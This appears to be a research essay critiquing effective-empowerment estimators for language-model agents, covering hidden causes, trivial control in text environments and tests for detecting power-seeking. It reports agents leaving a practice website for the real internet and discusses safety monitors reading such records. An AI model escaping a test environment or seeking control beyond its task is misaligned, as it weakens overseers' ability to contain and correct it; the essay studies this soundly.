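
The random picture adds nothing to the score because it doesn't reveal which button the agent pressed. With exact averages over real outcomes, the formula keeps the score at or below the true mutual information between skills and final states, because the codes can't add more information than the penalty subtracts.

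The penalty depends on real outcomes, however, so it cannot apply to an action the agent has not tried. Levy and colleagues explain that a new action may therefore raise the score at first, which encourages the agent to try it. The agent can then drop the action if it leads nowhere new. They also warn that, with a large set of skills, training may settle on codes that treat redundant skills as distinct, so they train a fresh model before deciding how large the set should be.

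LPE was tested in very noisy worlds. In one, each action ended by moving the agent to the matching spot in one of four rooms, chosen at random. In another, the agent moved across a coloured pattern in which every pixel changed after each action. A third world, about driving a car out of a valley, had no randomness. The table compares the size of the skill sets learned by LPE and by three versions of an older method, measured by a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and final states, converted to bits.

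| World | Older method with the true simulator | LPE | Older method with a learned simulator | Older method with learned codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, with an object to move | 12.6 | 12.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Changing pattern, with an object to move | 8.7 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Car in a valley | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 6.3 |

LPE did about as well as the method with the true simulator, and the noise didn't stop it from finding skills with distinct effects. This is good evidence that LPE can find control in a noisy world, but weaker evidence about false readings, because the agent had substantial control in every test and Levy and colleagues don't report a test in which the actions had no effect. LPE also plans each sequence of actions without reacting to events along the way, so it can miss longer-term control.

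The learned simulator did almost as well as the true one in the valley but far worse in the two noisy worlds. Levy and colleagues say that this kind of model is poor at representing separate clusters of outcomes, such as matching spots in four different rooms. It blurs them together and so underestimates control. Suppose an agent moves along a line with a signal power of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, then lands at random in one of two rooms centred five metres either side of the start. Its position within the room still shows how it moved, so it has about 3.3 bits of control. A model that describes all the outcomes with a single bell curve needs a variance of about 25 to cover both rooms, so it estimates only 0.03 bits.

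## Correlation mistaken for control

Even with unlimited data and a perfect estimator, effective empowerment can be high for an action that has no effect. It measures how well an agent's actions predict later states, and an action can predict a state without causing it.

Suppose someone privately tells an agent to go left or right, with equal odds. The agent first writes a note naming the side, then goes there. Someone who hasn't seen the note has 1 bit of uncertainty about where the agent will end up, and someone who has seen it has none, so the note carries 1 bit of information about the final position. But if someone had secretly swapped the note for one naming the other side, the agent would have gone to the same place.

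Classical empowerment assigns the note a value of zero. In their 2014 paper, Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as the "maximal potential causal flow" from an agent's actions to what it later senses. In their 2013 introduction to the field, they explain that calculating it requires the probabilities of what follows when someone intervenes to set the action. Recorded behaviour can replace such interventions only if nothing influences both the action and the outcome, and the outcome doesn't influence the action.

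Effective empowerment uses the actions that the agent chose. If g is the private instruction, s the current state and s* the later one, the probabilities for recorded and imposed actions are

recorded: p(s* | s, a) = Σ p(g | s, a) p(s* | s, a, g)

imposed: p(s* | s, do(a)) = Σ p(g | s) p(s* | s, a, g)

where do(a) stands for an action that someone imposes. A recorded action is evidence about the instruction, so it changes the odds of each g. An imposed action is not, so the odds stay as they were. In the records, a note naming the left side means that the instruction was certainly "left". If someone else chose the note at random, the instruction is still equally likely to be either.

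An agent that writes itself a reminder and later obeys whatever it reads would leave exactly the same records as one whose note has no effect, so no estimator can distinguish the two using the records alone. Swapping the first agent's note would change where it went, so its note would have a real effect. Such an agent is a realistic possibility because language model agents often read their own earlier output.

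The hidden instruction also distorts the reading for the walk. The table shows how many bits of information each step gives about the final position when the note stays visible.

| Step | Recorded actions, instruction hidden | Recorded actions, instruction included | Actions imposed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the note | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Walking to one side | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the instruction is hidden, all the control is attributed to the note, because anyone who has read the note can already predict where the agent will go. Adding the instruction to the record removes this false reading for the note. But the walk still scores zero, because an agent that always obeys never varies its action once the instruction is fixed.

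### Hidden goals, memories and plans

If an observation shows everything relevant about the world, a hidden goal can't create a false link between an agent's action and the next state, because that state depends only on the current state and the action. The goal can still create a false link between the action and later states, because it also guides the actions the agent takes in between. Classical empowerment avoids this problem by treating the whole sequence of moves as the action.

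EELMA pairs a single action with an observation from a random number of steps later. The gap averages about ten steps with the discount factor of 0.9 that Song and colleagues used to calculate the maximum in their games. They describe the agent's choice as depending on both the state and the prompt, which includes the agent's instructions, memories and reasoning. But EELMA's formula uses only the current observation, the action and the later observation.

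In Gridworld, the agent's goal is in the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the prompt, and the observation lists only the positions of the agent and the boxes. If the goal were five squares to the left or right in a long corridor, the agent's first move would reveal the direction, so it would carry 1 bit about the agent's position ten steps later. The agent controls where it ends up, but not through the first move alone, because if someone forced that move to go the wrong way, the agent could turn round and still reach the goal by the seventh step.

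It isn't clear how much of the empowerment estimate in Gridworld comes from this correlation. Many moves there do have lasting effects, especially those that push boxes. Comparing the estimate with counts can't settle the question, because Song and colleagues counted outcomes in recorded games, where the hidden goal links actions to later positions in the same way. The hidden goal could also help explain why the estimate fell so sharply without step-by-step reasoning. An agent that reasons about its goal is more likely to move towards it, so its moves reveal more about where it is going.

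In Tower of Hanoi, the agent's observation includes the goal. But the paper's examples of reworded states list only the disks on each rod, so the estimator's input may have lacked the goal in some tests.

The login test, in which the agent first had to find the username and password, may contain a real case of the misplaced credit in the table. Typing a valid username averaged 0.448 bits, and typing a valid password averaged 0.210. A username alone doesn't log the agent in, but an agent that types a valid one has probably found the login details and is about to enter the password. The password is then less surprising. The username does have some real effect, since the login fails without it, and estimation error may account for part of the gap. But Song and colleagues consider the password more critical, so its lower score is hard to explain as a measure of control.

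Their theoretical argument for measuring performance with effective empowerment also relies on the goal. They adapt a proof from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which treats the agent's actions and a sufficiently distant later state as connected only through the goal. Two things connected only through a third can't share more information with each other than either shares with the third. For such distant states, effective empowerment therefore can't exceed the number of bits that the actions carry about the goal. A high reading then means that the agent's behaviour reveals what it is trying to achieve.

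Besides goals, an agent's plans and knowledge can be hidden causes. If an agent picks a plan at random, keeps it in memory and follows it for the next ten steps, its first action reveals the plan. An agent may also know something about the world that the current observation leaves out. If it read a maintenance notice earlier and now warns a user that a website is about to close, the warning predicts the closure without causing it.

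### Dependence on habit

Effective empowerment also depends on how much the agent's choices vary. In a predictable world where every action leads to a different next state, the mutual information between action and next state equals the entropy of the action. An agent that always makes the same good choice therefore scores zero, and one that acts at random gets the maximum. Over several steps, a random agent can still come close to the maximum if its actions have lasting effects.

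Skill can hide control in another way. A driver who corrects perfectly for every gust of wind keeps the car in the middle of the lane. Because the car's position never changes, its mutual information with the steering is zero, even though a random turn of the wheel would move the car.

For a language model, the variation depends partly on the sampling temperature, which controls how random each word choice is. At temperature 0, the model always takes its most likely option. Suppose a model chooses among the buttons of the four-lamp panel in a single word and, at temperature 1, gives the best button a 97% probability and each of the others 1%. Its effective empowerment is 0.24 bits. Raising the temperature to 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results, so the best button's probability drops to 77% and effective empowerment rises to 1.15 bits. The panel and the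 model's underlying preferences are the same, but the model now presses a wrong button almost a quarter of the time.

Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem of hidden causes. At temperature 0, a model that receives the same full input always takes the same action. If its actions still vary after the same recorded observation, something unrecorded must be causing the variation, such as the goal or the agent's memory. The whole empowerment reading then depends on these hidden inputs, which may also affect the agent's later actions.

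This makes it risky to compare models by effective empowerment alone. Song and colleagues tested several models on WebArena, a set of realistic practice websites. On its copy of Reddit, OpenAI's o3 completed 17.1% of the tasks and the older GPT-4o 14.2%, yet EELMA estimated 0.39 bits for o3 and 0.71 for GPT-4o. Song and colleagues point out that o3 tended to take more steps, which lowered its score on their main measure of performance. Another possible reason is that o3 chose more consistently when it saw the same page. The paper doesn't report the models' temperatures or how much each model's choices varied on a given page, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

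The variety of actions doesn't explain all of EELMA's results. Across 16 combinations of model and website, the entropy of the agents' actions had a rank correlation of 0.09 with performance, compared with 0.39 for EELMA. Still, a comparison between models should report the entropy of the actions in each state alongside the empowerment estimate, because that entropy is the upper limit on effective empowerment. A model that scores 0.2 bits out of a possible 0.2 has a lower estimate than one that scores 0.5 out of 2, even though the first model's actions can be fully determined from the outcome.

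### Echoed actions

A later observation may just repeat the action. Suppose an agent has four buttons, and pressing one does nothing except display its name on the next screen. If the agent presses them at random, its choice of button provides 2 bits of information about the next screen.

The reading shrinks when the later observation comes from a random number of steps ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9, only one in ten sampled screens is the very next one, and the rest show a button the agent pressed later. If the screens don't show how far ahead they are, the reading is only 0.02 bits. If every screen has a step number, as the observations in Gridworld do, an observer can tell which screens contain the echo, and the reading is 0.2 bits. A screen that lists every button pressed so far gives the full 2 bits at any distance. A chat transcript is such a list, so an estimator that treats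 the whole transcript as the state will report "control" in almost anything the agent writes.

An echo is a real effect of the action, unlike the link between the note and the walk. An imposed action would also appear on the next screen, so imposing actions doesn't remove the reading. This control is trivial, and the remedy is to delete the repeated text before estimating anything.

The prompt for EELMA's web agents contains the page, its address, the agent's objective and a line with the previous action. The paper doesn't make clear whether the estimator's input included that line. It gives the observation type as the page's accessibility tree, a simplified outline of its contents, which suggests that the line was left out. In that case there was no echo from that line, but the objective was probably left out too and remained a hidden cause. If the input was the whole prompt, it included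 the objective but also the echo.

### The case for effective empowerment

Effective empowerment is still useful despite these problems, because it describes what an agent does, whereas classical empowerment also counts options the agent would never use. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses it partly for this reason, so that an assistant increases people's influence through things they actually do. But ignoring unused options can be a weakness when judging a model's safety, because a model that could delete a company's records but hasn't yet tried gets no score for that ability.

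Effective empowerment has the practical advantage of needing only recorded behaviour, so nobody has to restart the environment or make an agent take random actions in a working shop or email account. A prediction can also be useful even when it isn't evidence of control. For example, a monitor that notices an agent typing a valid username gets a warning before the login succeeds, whether or not the username caused the success. In early screening like this, nobody has to settle the causal question until they need to explain the reading.

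### Imposing the actions

The most direct remedy is to choose the actions at random. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to find the moments when a robot can affect a particular object, such as when its arm is close enough to touch it. They calculate the mutual information between the robot's action and the object's next state as if the robot chose evenly among all its actions. In the notation of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, this is the plain average of d(a) before any reweighting:

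C(s) = average over a of d(a)

The result doesn't depend on how the robot usually chooses its actions. It is a lower bound on one-step empowerment, because a mix other than the even one might give a higher value. Seitzer and colleagues also prove that if there is no dependence under an imposed mix that gives every action some chance, there is none under any other imposed mix, so the even mix is enough to decide whether the robot has any control.

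The measure applies to situations, not to individual actions. If the arm is next to the object but moves away, the robot still counts as in control, because a different movement would have pushed the object.

The measure was compared with the true causal links in two simulated tasks. Its average precision, a score with a maximum of 1, was 0.98 when an agent had to slide an object by hitting it and 0.96 when a robot arm had to pick one up. A baseline that used entropy scored 0.47 and 0.73, respectively.

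Seitzer and colleagues sometimes calculated the effects of random actions inside a model instead of carrying them out. An arm that moves at random seldom touches anything, so they trained the model on data from other behaviour. They acknowledge that this causes some bias, but found that it worked better in practice. Their model predicts only one step ahead from a full description of the state, where a hidden goal causes little error. A model trained on records of the note-writing agent to predict its final position would wrongly learn that the notes determine where the agent goes. Choosing random notes inside that model would repeat the mistake, so someone has to impose them in the real environment or in a simulator that runs the agent itself.

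When imposing an action on a language model agent, one that the agent has taken in the same state under a different instruction is a better choice than random text, most of which would be an invalid command. For example, an experimenter could insert a note naming the left side into a run where the instruction was "right", then let the agent continue. If each action is imposed as often as the agent usually takes it, the measurement preserves the agent's usual mix of actions but breaks the link between action and goal.

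Changing one action can still understate the control of an agent that corrects its mistakes, as in the corridor. Researchers could instead randomly assign the agent's instruction and estimate the mutual information between the instruction and the final state, to measure how well the agent brings about what it intends. The agent in the corridor would score 1 bit, and researchers would not need to divide the credit between its moves.

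### Directed information

When the agent and the world keep responding to each other, some of the mutual information between their histories comes from the world's effect on the agent. Directed information separates the two directions. For actions A and observations O over n rounds, with the action first in each round, it is

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

The measure counts only the information each observation carries about the actions before it, excluding anything earlier observations already predicted. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) credits Capdepuy with using it in 2011 to define empowerment for agents that react to what they observe.

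Suppose a screen shows one of four patterns at random in each round, and the agent presses the matching button in the next round. After 11 rounds, the history of patterns and the history of presses share 20 bits of information, two for each of the ten patterns that have a matching press. All 20 bits run from the screen to the agent, and the directed information from agent to screen is zero because no press helps to predict a later pattern.

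*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure to any chosen stretch of actions and observations. It calls the flow of information from observations to actions the agent's plasticity. The extended measure conditions on everything recorded before the chosen stretch, which removes the effect of any common cause in that record. In the paper's example, an agent's first action fixes both its third action and the fourth observation. If the measure ignored the first action, the third would appear to influence the fourth observation.

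An estimate can't remove the effect of a common cause that the record leaves out. If the record contains the note, the walk and the final position but not the private instruction, the directed information for the whole episode is 1 bit, which is correct because the agent does control where it ends up. But when Abel and colleagues' measure divides that total between the two actions, it assigns the full bit to the note and none to the walk.

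## False and trivial readings in text environments

An agent that works through text sees only a description of the state of a shop or a database, and the description can change when the state doesn't. Song and colleagues define effective empowerment over the underlying state but estimate it from the text, so the estimate can differ greatly from the quantity they define.

Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, proves limits on the difference between an agent's capacity to control the text and its capacity to control the state. The first can exceed the second by at most the uncertainty about the text that remains once the state is known. If a shop refuses four different requests with four different messages and changes nothing, the agent has 2 bits of control over the text and none over the shop. Control over the state can also exceed control over the text. If the system answers "Done"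 after every change, an agent that can make four different changes has 2 bits of control over the shop and none over the text.

The four refusals inflate the estimate by 2 bits if it is meant to measure control over the shop. The estimate is correct as a measure of control over the text, but that control is trivial and is little evidence of power.

### Wording, identifiers and growing records

In a text environment, the same situation can be worded in many ways. Randomly rewording the outcomes inflates an empowerment estimate made by counting, while randomly rewording the starting states pushes the estimate towards zero, as in the reworded Gridworld. If the agent's action selects the wording, the agent does have control, but it is trivial because it is only control over the wording.

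A tiny difference in wording can also count as much as a large difference in substance. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for simulated robots in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*. In a world without randomness, mutual information reaches its maximum once no two of the robot's skills pass through the same state, however close their paths are. They add a little noise to the robot's actions so that nearby paths overlap. It is less obvious how to blur two sentences that differ by one word.

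A clock on a page runs the same way whatever the agent does, but it can inflate empowerment estimates, as serial numbers do, because each reading is different. Advertisements, new posts and stock levels also change by themselves, and they inflate estimates when there are too few observations to show that the agent doesn't influence them.

An agent's actions sometimes do affect the time it sees. If one search takes a second and another takes ten, the time on the next page is enough to tell which one the agent ran. This control is real but trivial, and deleting the times removes it.

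Customer names and order numbers are harder to classify because they usually stay the same throughout a run. EELMA's networks learn to distinguish the true later observation from observations taken from other runs. If the customer's name is on every page, the networks can identify the right page by the name alone and gain little from learning what the actions do, which tends to make the empowerment estimate too low.

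The opposite happens if the name is missing from the current page but appears in the action and on later pages. With 50 equally common customers, the typed name can carry log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits of information about the later pages. This value isn't inflated, but much of the mutual information may come from the customer's identity, which is a hidden cause of both the action and the later pages.

The record also grows with everything the agent writes. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, treat the program text so far as the state when they train an assistant for programmers. They define the programmer's effective empowerment as the mutual information between the next piece of text the programmer writes, ℓₙ₊₁, and the future text, ℓ⁺. As Ellis and colleagues note, it has an upper limit:

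I(ℓₙ₊₁; ℓ⁺ | text so far) ≤ H(ℓₙ₊₁ | text so far)

If nobody deletes anything and the future text includes the next piece, effective empowerment is just how unpredictable the programmer's writing is, because anyone who reads the finished program can see what the programmer wrote. A programmer who picks one of eight equally likely variable names gets 3 bits, although the program does the same thing with any of them. One who chooses between two equally likely algorithms gets 1 bit. Someone typing letters at random gets 4.7 bits per letter.

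This may not matter for their purpose. Their assistant learns to complete text only as long as a language model can predict it, and to stop where the programmer probably has a decision to make. Unpredictability can mark such a decision even though it doesn't measure how much depends on it. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred the assistant to the alternative, and they accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the alternative's.

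### Invalid tool calls in customer service

Song and colleagues tested EELMA on τ-bench, in which an agent does customer-service work by calling software tools. Another language model plays the customer (Sierra, *τ-bench*). The agents were the 1.5-, 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from 2024.

On the 50 airline tasks, the effective empowerment estimates rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and the models' rewards were in the same order. This is weak evidence that empowerment tracks ability. Three models would fall into the right order by chance one time in six, and the best and worst models were only three tasks apart, with pass rates of 34% and 28%. EELMA's training runs on the same web records also differed by up to 0.12 bits, which is more than the 0.03-bit gap between the two larger models.

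The tasks are also a poor measure of skill. In Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than any of the Qwen models. Some customers ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and in those cases the benchmark counts doing nothing as success. A model could still pass some tasks through skill and fail others by acting when it should have refused, but the pass rates alone can't show whether it did.

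The models passed only 3% to 7% of the 115 retail tasks, and the order of the empowerment estimates reversed, with smaller models getting higher estimates. The smaller models invented many different invalid tool calls and received many different error messages. The tasks were feasible for GPT-4o, also from 2024, which Sierra lists with a success rate of 60%.

Song and colleagues conclude that empowerment tracks ability when models behave differently in ways that matter to the task, but becomes less informative when all of them perform near the floor. Judged against the empty-response agent, which passed 6% of the retail tasks, the Qwen models were near the floor on those tasks. But by the same standard they were at or below the floor on the airline tasks, where empowerment still ranked them correctly. The number of invalid calls may explain the difference better than the pass rate does.

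These agents are also far behind later ones. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), models released in 2025 passed 10% to 54% of the same 50 airline tasks. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the 26 tasks without known flaws such as wrong answer keys, and the most accurate agent listed passes 83.1% of them. Agents like that probably make fewer invalid calls, so the retail result may not apply to them.

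### Output diversity or control?

Song and colleagues say that the retail reading reflects "output diversity rather than task-relevant control." But diversity alone can't produce a high true value, which is the entropy of the outputs minus their entropy once the agent's action is known. If the outputs vary at random, the two are equal. For example, if an agent makes eight different invalid calls equally often and the system answers each with one of eight error messages at random, the true value is 3 − 3 = 0 bits.

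If each invalid call has its own error message, the result is 3 − 0 = 3 bits. The agent does control which message it gets. A set of error messages is a small area where the agent can switch between many states, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent rewarded for effective empowerment could stay in such an area.

So if the retail estimates are roughly accurate as measurements of the text, they show trivial control. But Song and colleagues wanted to measure influence on the underlying state, and Zhu and colleagues describe the database as the only environment state in τ-bench. An invalid call doesn't change the database, so by that definition anything the error messages add to the estimates is inflation.

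There may also be ordinary estimation error. EELMA usually measures effects several steps ahead, so an error message that disappears after one step should add little. With the discount factor used in the games, an echo of 2 bits on the next screen shrank to 0.2 bits or less. The messages could dominate the reading only if they lasted longer, for example because the observation includes the conversation so far.

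A simple test would be to replace every error message with the single word "error" and run the estimator again. If the smaller models' scores then fell below those of the larger ones, the wording of the messages caused the reversal. Shuffling the actions among similar states would show how much of the reading remains when there is no control.

### Leaving the practice website

The tests on WebArena's practice websites used four models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. On the copy of Reddit, Qwen completed few tasks, but its estimated effective empowerment was close to that of GPT-4o-mini (0.42 bits) and o3 (0.39). Song and colleagues found that Qwen left the practice site in 43 of 106 runs, more than twice as often as any other model. Of its visits elsewhere, 57% were to the real Reddit, 18% were to Reddit's help pages and 21% ended on a blank page. Song and colleagues call this "jailbreaking"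 but attribute it mostly to confusion between the copy and the original.

The paper describes the outside visits as "artificially" inflating the estimate in its results, but in its discussion it gives Qwen's behaviour as an example of genuine control that is irrelevant to the task. These descriptions can't both be true of the same bits, because an estimate that correctly measures genuine control isn't inflated.

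Leaving the site was a real effect of the agent's actions. An agent that types a different address gets a different page, and the same page would load if someone imposed that address. But the choice between staying and leaving explains only a little of the score. When 41% of runs end outside the site, knowing whether a run did so provides at most 0.97 bits, or about 0.05 bits per step over a 20-step run.

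The rest of the score must come either from what Qwen did on the practice site or from its choices among outside pages. Choosing between the real Reddit and its help pages is also control. But posts and advertisements on live pages also change by themselves, and each page may appear only once or twice in the records, so a network can easily memorise coincidences. Both descriptions could therefore be partly right, about different parts of the score. To separate them, researchers could replace every outside page with the label "outside" and see how far the estimate falls, then repeat the same action several times on the outside pages to check for real effects.

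Whether the control is irrelevant also depends on the purpose of the measurement. It didn't help with the assigned tasks, but an agent that reaches the open internet from a test environment may be able to do things that matter more than those tasks. For a safety monitor, evidence that the agent reached the internet could be the most useful part of the record.

### Shopping and the link with success

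Song and colleagues found no relation between effective empowerment and reward on WebArena's shopping site. GPT-4o had the highest estimated empowerment of the three OpenAI models at 0.69 bits, followed by o3 at 0.55 and GPT-4o-mini at 0.50. But GPT-4o completed 24 of the 187 tasks, compared with 28 for o3 and 29 for GPT-4o-mini.

Song and colleagues suggest that the models could move around the shop well enough but struggled to reason about prices. That is plausible, since a typical task is to find the price range of a type of printer. Alternatively, there may have been no real difference in performance to track, because chance alone could easily produce a gap of five tasks out of 187.

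An agent can also easily get trivial control in a shop. Each search brings up a different page of products, so the agent has a lot of control over what it sees without changing anything in the shop. The assigned task adds correlation between searches and later pages. An agent looking for a printer types "printer" and reads about printers for the next ten steps, so the search predicts later pages partly because the agent still has the same goal.

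On the other three sites, Song and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between effective empowerment and reward. These can't be rank correlations across only four models, because with four items and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.8, 0.6 and so on in steps of 0.2. The calculation probably treated the estimator's three training runs as separate points. Those runs repeat the estimate for the same agents, so the evidence on each site still comes from four models.

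### Comparison with diversity scores

Measuring only the variety of what an agent does would be much easier than training EELMA, so Song and colleagues compared effective empowerment with five simple scores. The table shows each one's rank correlation with reward (discounted so that slower successes count for less) across 16 pairs of model and website in WebArena and six pairs of model and job in τ-bench.

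| Score | WebArena | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment (EELMA) | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Entropy of the states visited | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| Entropy of the actions | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| Share of states covered | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Length of the run | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Ratio of unique states | −0.38 | 0.60 |

Effective empowerment has the highest correlation in both columns. The direction of the result makes sense because a model that tries one invalid call after another visits many states, and a score without the subtraction rises with each of them.

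The size of the advantage is uncertain, however. Two unrelated rankings of six items would have a correlation of at least 0.71, positive or negative, about 14% of the time. Unrelated rankings of 16 items would reach 0.39 about as often. The ratio of unique states also does nearly as well as effective empowerment on τ-bench, although it does badly on WebArena.

Pooling the two jobs also hides the retail failure. Suppose all three airline results rank above all three retail results in both reward and empowerment, with the airline order exactly right and the retail order exactly backwards. The correlation across the six points would still be 0.77. A value of 0.71 is therefore compatible with an estimator that ranks the retail models in reverse order. Song and colleagues acknowledge the pooling and call the τ-bench values descriptive. But in their plain-language summary for the conference, they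 write that empowerment "reliably predicts" performance in web browsing and customer service, which the retail and shopping results contradict.

### Asking a language model for a score

An even easier method is to describe a situation to a language model and ask how much empowerment the agent has. Song and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash in Gridworld and Tower of Hanoi, and reported that the model overestimated empowerment by a factor of 10 to 25.

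That factor means very little, because the prompt's scale runs from 0 to 10 while the reference values are in bits. A score of 9 to 10 stands for nearly certain control of outcomes, so an agent that can reliably open either of two doors, and opens them equally often, should get 9 or 10. Its effective empowerment is 1 bit, so a sensible score would look like an overestimate by a factor of nine or ten.

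The reference average in Gridworld was 0.134 bits, so scores 10 to 25 times as large range from 1.3 to 3.4. If these scores are read as points rather than bits, the prompt's labels for them range from "minimal influence" to "weak coupling to outcomes", which seems a fair description of 0.134 bits.

The prompt also defines empowerment as a maximum over ways of behaving, whereas the reference is a different quantity, effective empowerment. The example in the prompt gives the number of different actions and next states, with samples of each, but not which action led to which state. Without those pairs, the model can't work out how much uncertainty about the next state remains once the action is known, unless it reconstructs the outcomes from the rules of the game. Song and colleagues complain that the model confuses diversity of outcomes with empowerment, but most of the information in the prompt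 is about diversity.

Language models may still be bad at estimating empowerment. A fair test would give the model the full table of actions and outcomes, ask for effective empowerment in bits, and include some cases where the actions do nothing. Comparing the model's ranking of the states by empowerment with the correct ranking would avoid the problem of units.

### Other estimators and a filter for relevance

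No independent group appears to have repeated the text experiments. The closest comparison is by Garg and colleagues, who adapted EELMA's approach to simulated robots and compared it and three other methods with their own. The adapted version produced a reasonable but noisy map of where the robot had control, showing only the broad pattern. Of the other three methods, one gave its maximum value almost everywhere and another gave practically unlimited values.

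Their own method gave high values at the junctions of a maze and low values in dead ends. It also gave low values at the entrances to teleporters that send the agent to a random place, so it didn't mistake that noise for control. But they judged the maps by eye, because nobody can calculate the true values in these worlds. The robots also act through continuous movements instead of written commands, so the results don't confirm or refute EELMA's readings on text.

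A better estimator wouldn't remove trivial control. Csaky uses a small constructed world to show how much harm such control can do. The agent needs to find out a hidden 4-bit value, but it can also set an unrelated 8-bit variable to any value. An agent that only maximises empowerment works on the unrelated variable, because 8 bits are more than 4. It then has to guess the hidden value and is right 1 time in 16.

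Csaky's remedy is to count control over a variable only if setting it would help the agent learn something it needs or would change its later reward. With this filter and a perfect model of the world, the agent succeeds every time. In τ-bench, the filter would ignore an error message's wording unless that wording helped the agent correct its next call. But someone has to decide in advance what the agent needs to know and what counts as reward. Song and colleagues chose empowerment largely because it doesn't require anyone to specify goals, and the filter gives up part of that advantage.

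## From a high reading to a claim of power-seeking

An empowerment estimate measures the link between an agent's actions and what follows them, not the agent's reasons for acting. Someone who inherits a building has power over it without having sought any. A burglar trying random keys in a locked door is seeking power but doesn't have it yet. AI agents are often like the heir, because people give them access they didn't ask for. An agent deployed to run a company's servers could have a high reading on its first day.

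*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) defines power-seeking as an "active effort to acquire and maintain power in ways unintended by its designers". It tests separately for a preference for power as an end in itself, using multiple-choice questions with no task to complete, and for the pursuit of power as a means of completing a task. An empowerment reading can't detect either of these on its own. A claim of power-seeking based on a high reading needs four premises:

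1. The reading exceeds the null reading, which is what the estimator returns when actions have no effect.
2. The agent's actions cause the excess.
3. The resulting control covers resources, permissions or other people's options.
4. The agent chose the act for the sake of that control.

### Exceeding the null reading

Any high reading is open to the objection that the estimator would have returned it even if the agent's actions had no effect. To test this, researchers can shuffle the actions among records that share a starting state, then retrain the estimator from scratch on the shuffled records. If they only rerun the old estimator, the test will miss how much the reading was raised by coincidences it memorised in the original data, because shuffling breaks those coincidences up.

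The shuffle has to stay within each state. Suppose an agent always presses one useless button in a red room and another in a blue room, and the next screen shows the colour of the room. If the estimator doesn't account for which room the agent was in, the button seems to predict the colour and the reading is 1 bit. Shuffling across both rooms gives a null reading of zero, so the false bit looks real. Shuffling within each room changes nothing, so the null reading is also 1 bit and the original reading doesn't exceed it.

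One shuffle is not enough, because null readings vary by chance. With 19 shuffled copies, the reading for useless actions would exceed all 19 null readings about one time in 20. Song and colleagues report that EELMA takes about four hours to train on one processor, so training on 19 copies would take about three days.

Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, study how many samples such a test needs in principle. Detecting whether any dependence exists takes far fewer samples than learning all the probabilities. If the action, state and outcome can each take d values, learning the probabilities takes at least on the order of d³ samples, while a test can succeed with on the order of d^(7/4). For d = 100, ignoring constant factors, that is a million samples for learning and about 3,200 for testing. But the test needs several records with the same state,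 and when the states are text, someone first has to decide which ones count as the same.

Researchers can also add actions known to do nothing. The simplest is a random label attached to each record after the run, when it can't affect anything. Any reading above zero for the label is inflation. Unlike real actions, random labels don't include details of the page, so this check can miss errors that come from those details.

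Held-out data protects against memorised coincidences, including those involving serial numbers, which a shuffle does not catch. Researchers should hold out whole runs instead of single steps, because steps from the same run share names and order numbers that a network can memorise.

A reading that passes all these checks can still come from a hidden common cause, such as the instruction that led the agent both to write the note and to take the walk. The link between the note and the walk would also appear in new data, because the same instruction produces both.

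### Adding noise while control stays fixed

A null reading tests an estimator only where control is zero. Researchers also need to know whether noise changes the reading when the agent has some control. They can find out by adding more and more noise, unrelated to the agent's actions, to a test world where they know the true value.

The switch that fails 10% of the time gives an agent 0.53 bits of control over a lamp. Suppose a screen next to the lamp shows a random message after every press. The true value stays at 0.53 bits however many different messages the screen can show. The table shows the average reading from the plug-in estimator, which counts outcomes, after 100 presses on each setting.

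| Possible messages | Noise added (bits) | Outcome entropy (bits) | True control (bits) | Average reading (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 4 | 5 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 6 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 11 | 0.53 | 0.98 |

A reliable estimator would give the same reading in every row, but this one's readings rise to almost 1 bit, the maximum possible with two settings.

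The test works only if the true control is well below that maximum. On the panel where four buttons each light their own lamp, the reading is already at its limit of 2 bits and would stay there however much noise the researchers added, so even a bad estimator would pass.

Noise can also lower a reading, as the reworded descriptions in Tower of Hanoi may have done to EELMA's estimate. The test is therefore worth repeating at several levels of true control, including zero. Even then, it can't reveal errors unrelated to noise, such as hidden causes or text that repeats the agent's action.

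### Actions as the cause

If researchers can save and restore an environment's state, they can test directly what the actions do. They restore the state, impose an action chosen at random to rule out hidden causes, record the outcome and repeat.

They should also repeat each action many times, because the variation between repeats is the noise that empowerment subtracts. A simple version of the test compares pairs of outcomes and doesn't require estimating an entropy. On the four-lamp panel, two presses of the same button always give the same result, and presses of different buttons never do. If the buttons instead bring up one of 1,024 random patterns, both kinds of pair match about once in a thousand times, so the choice of button makes no difference.

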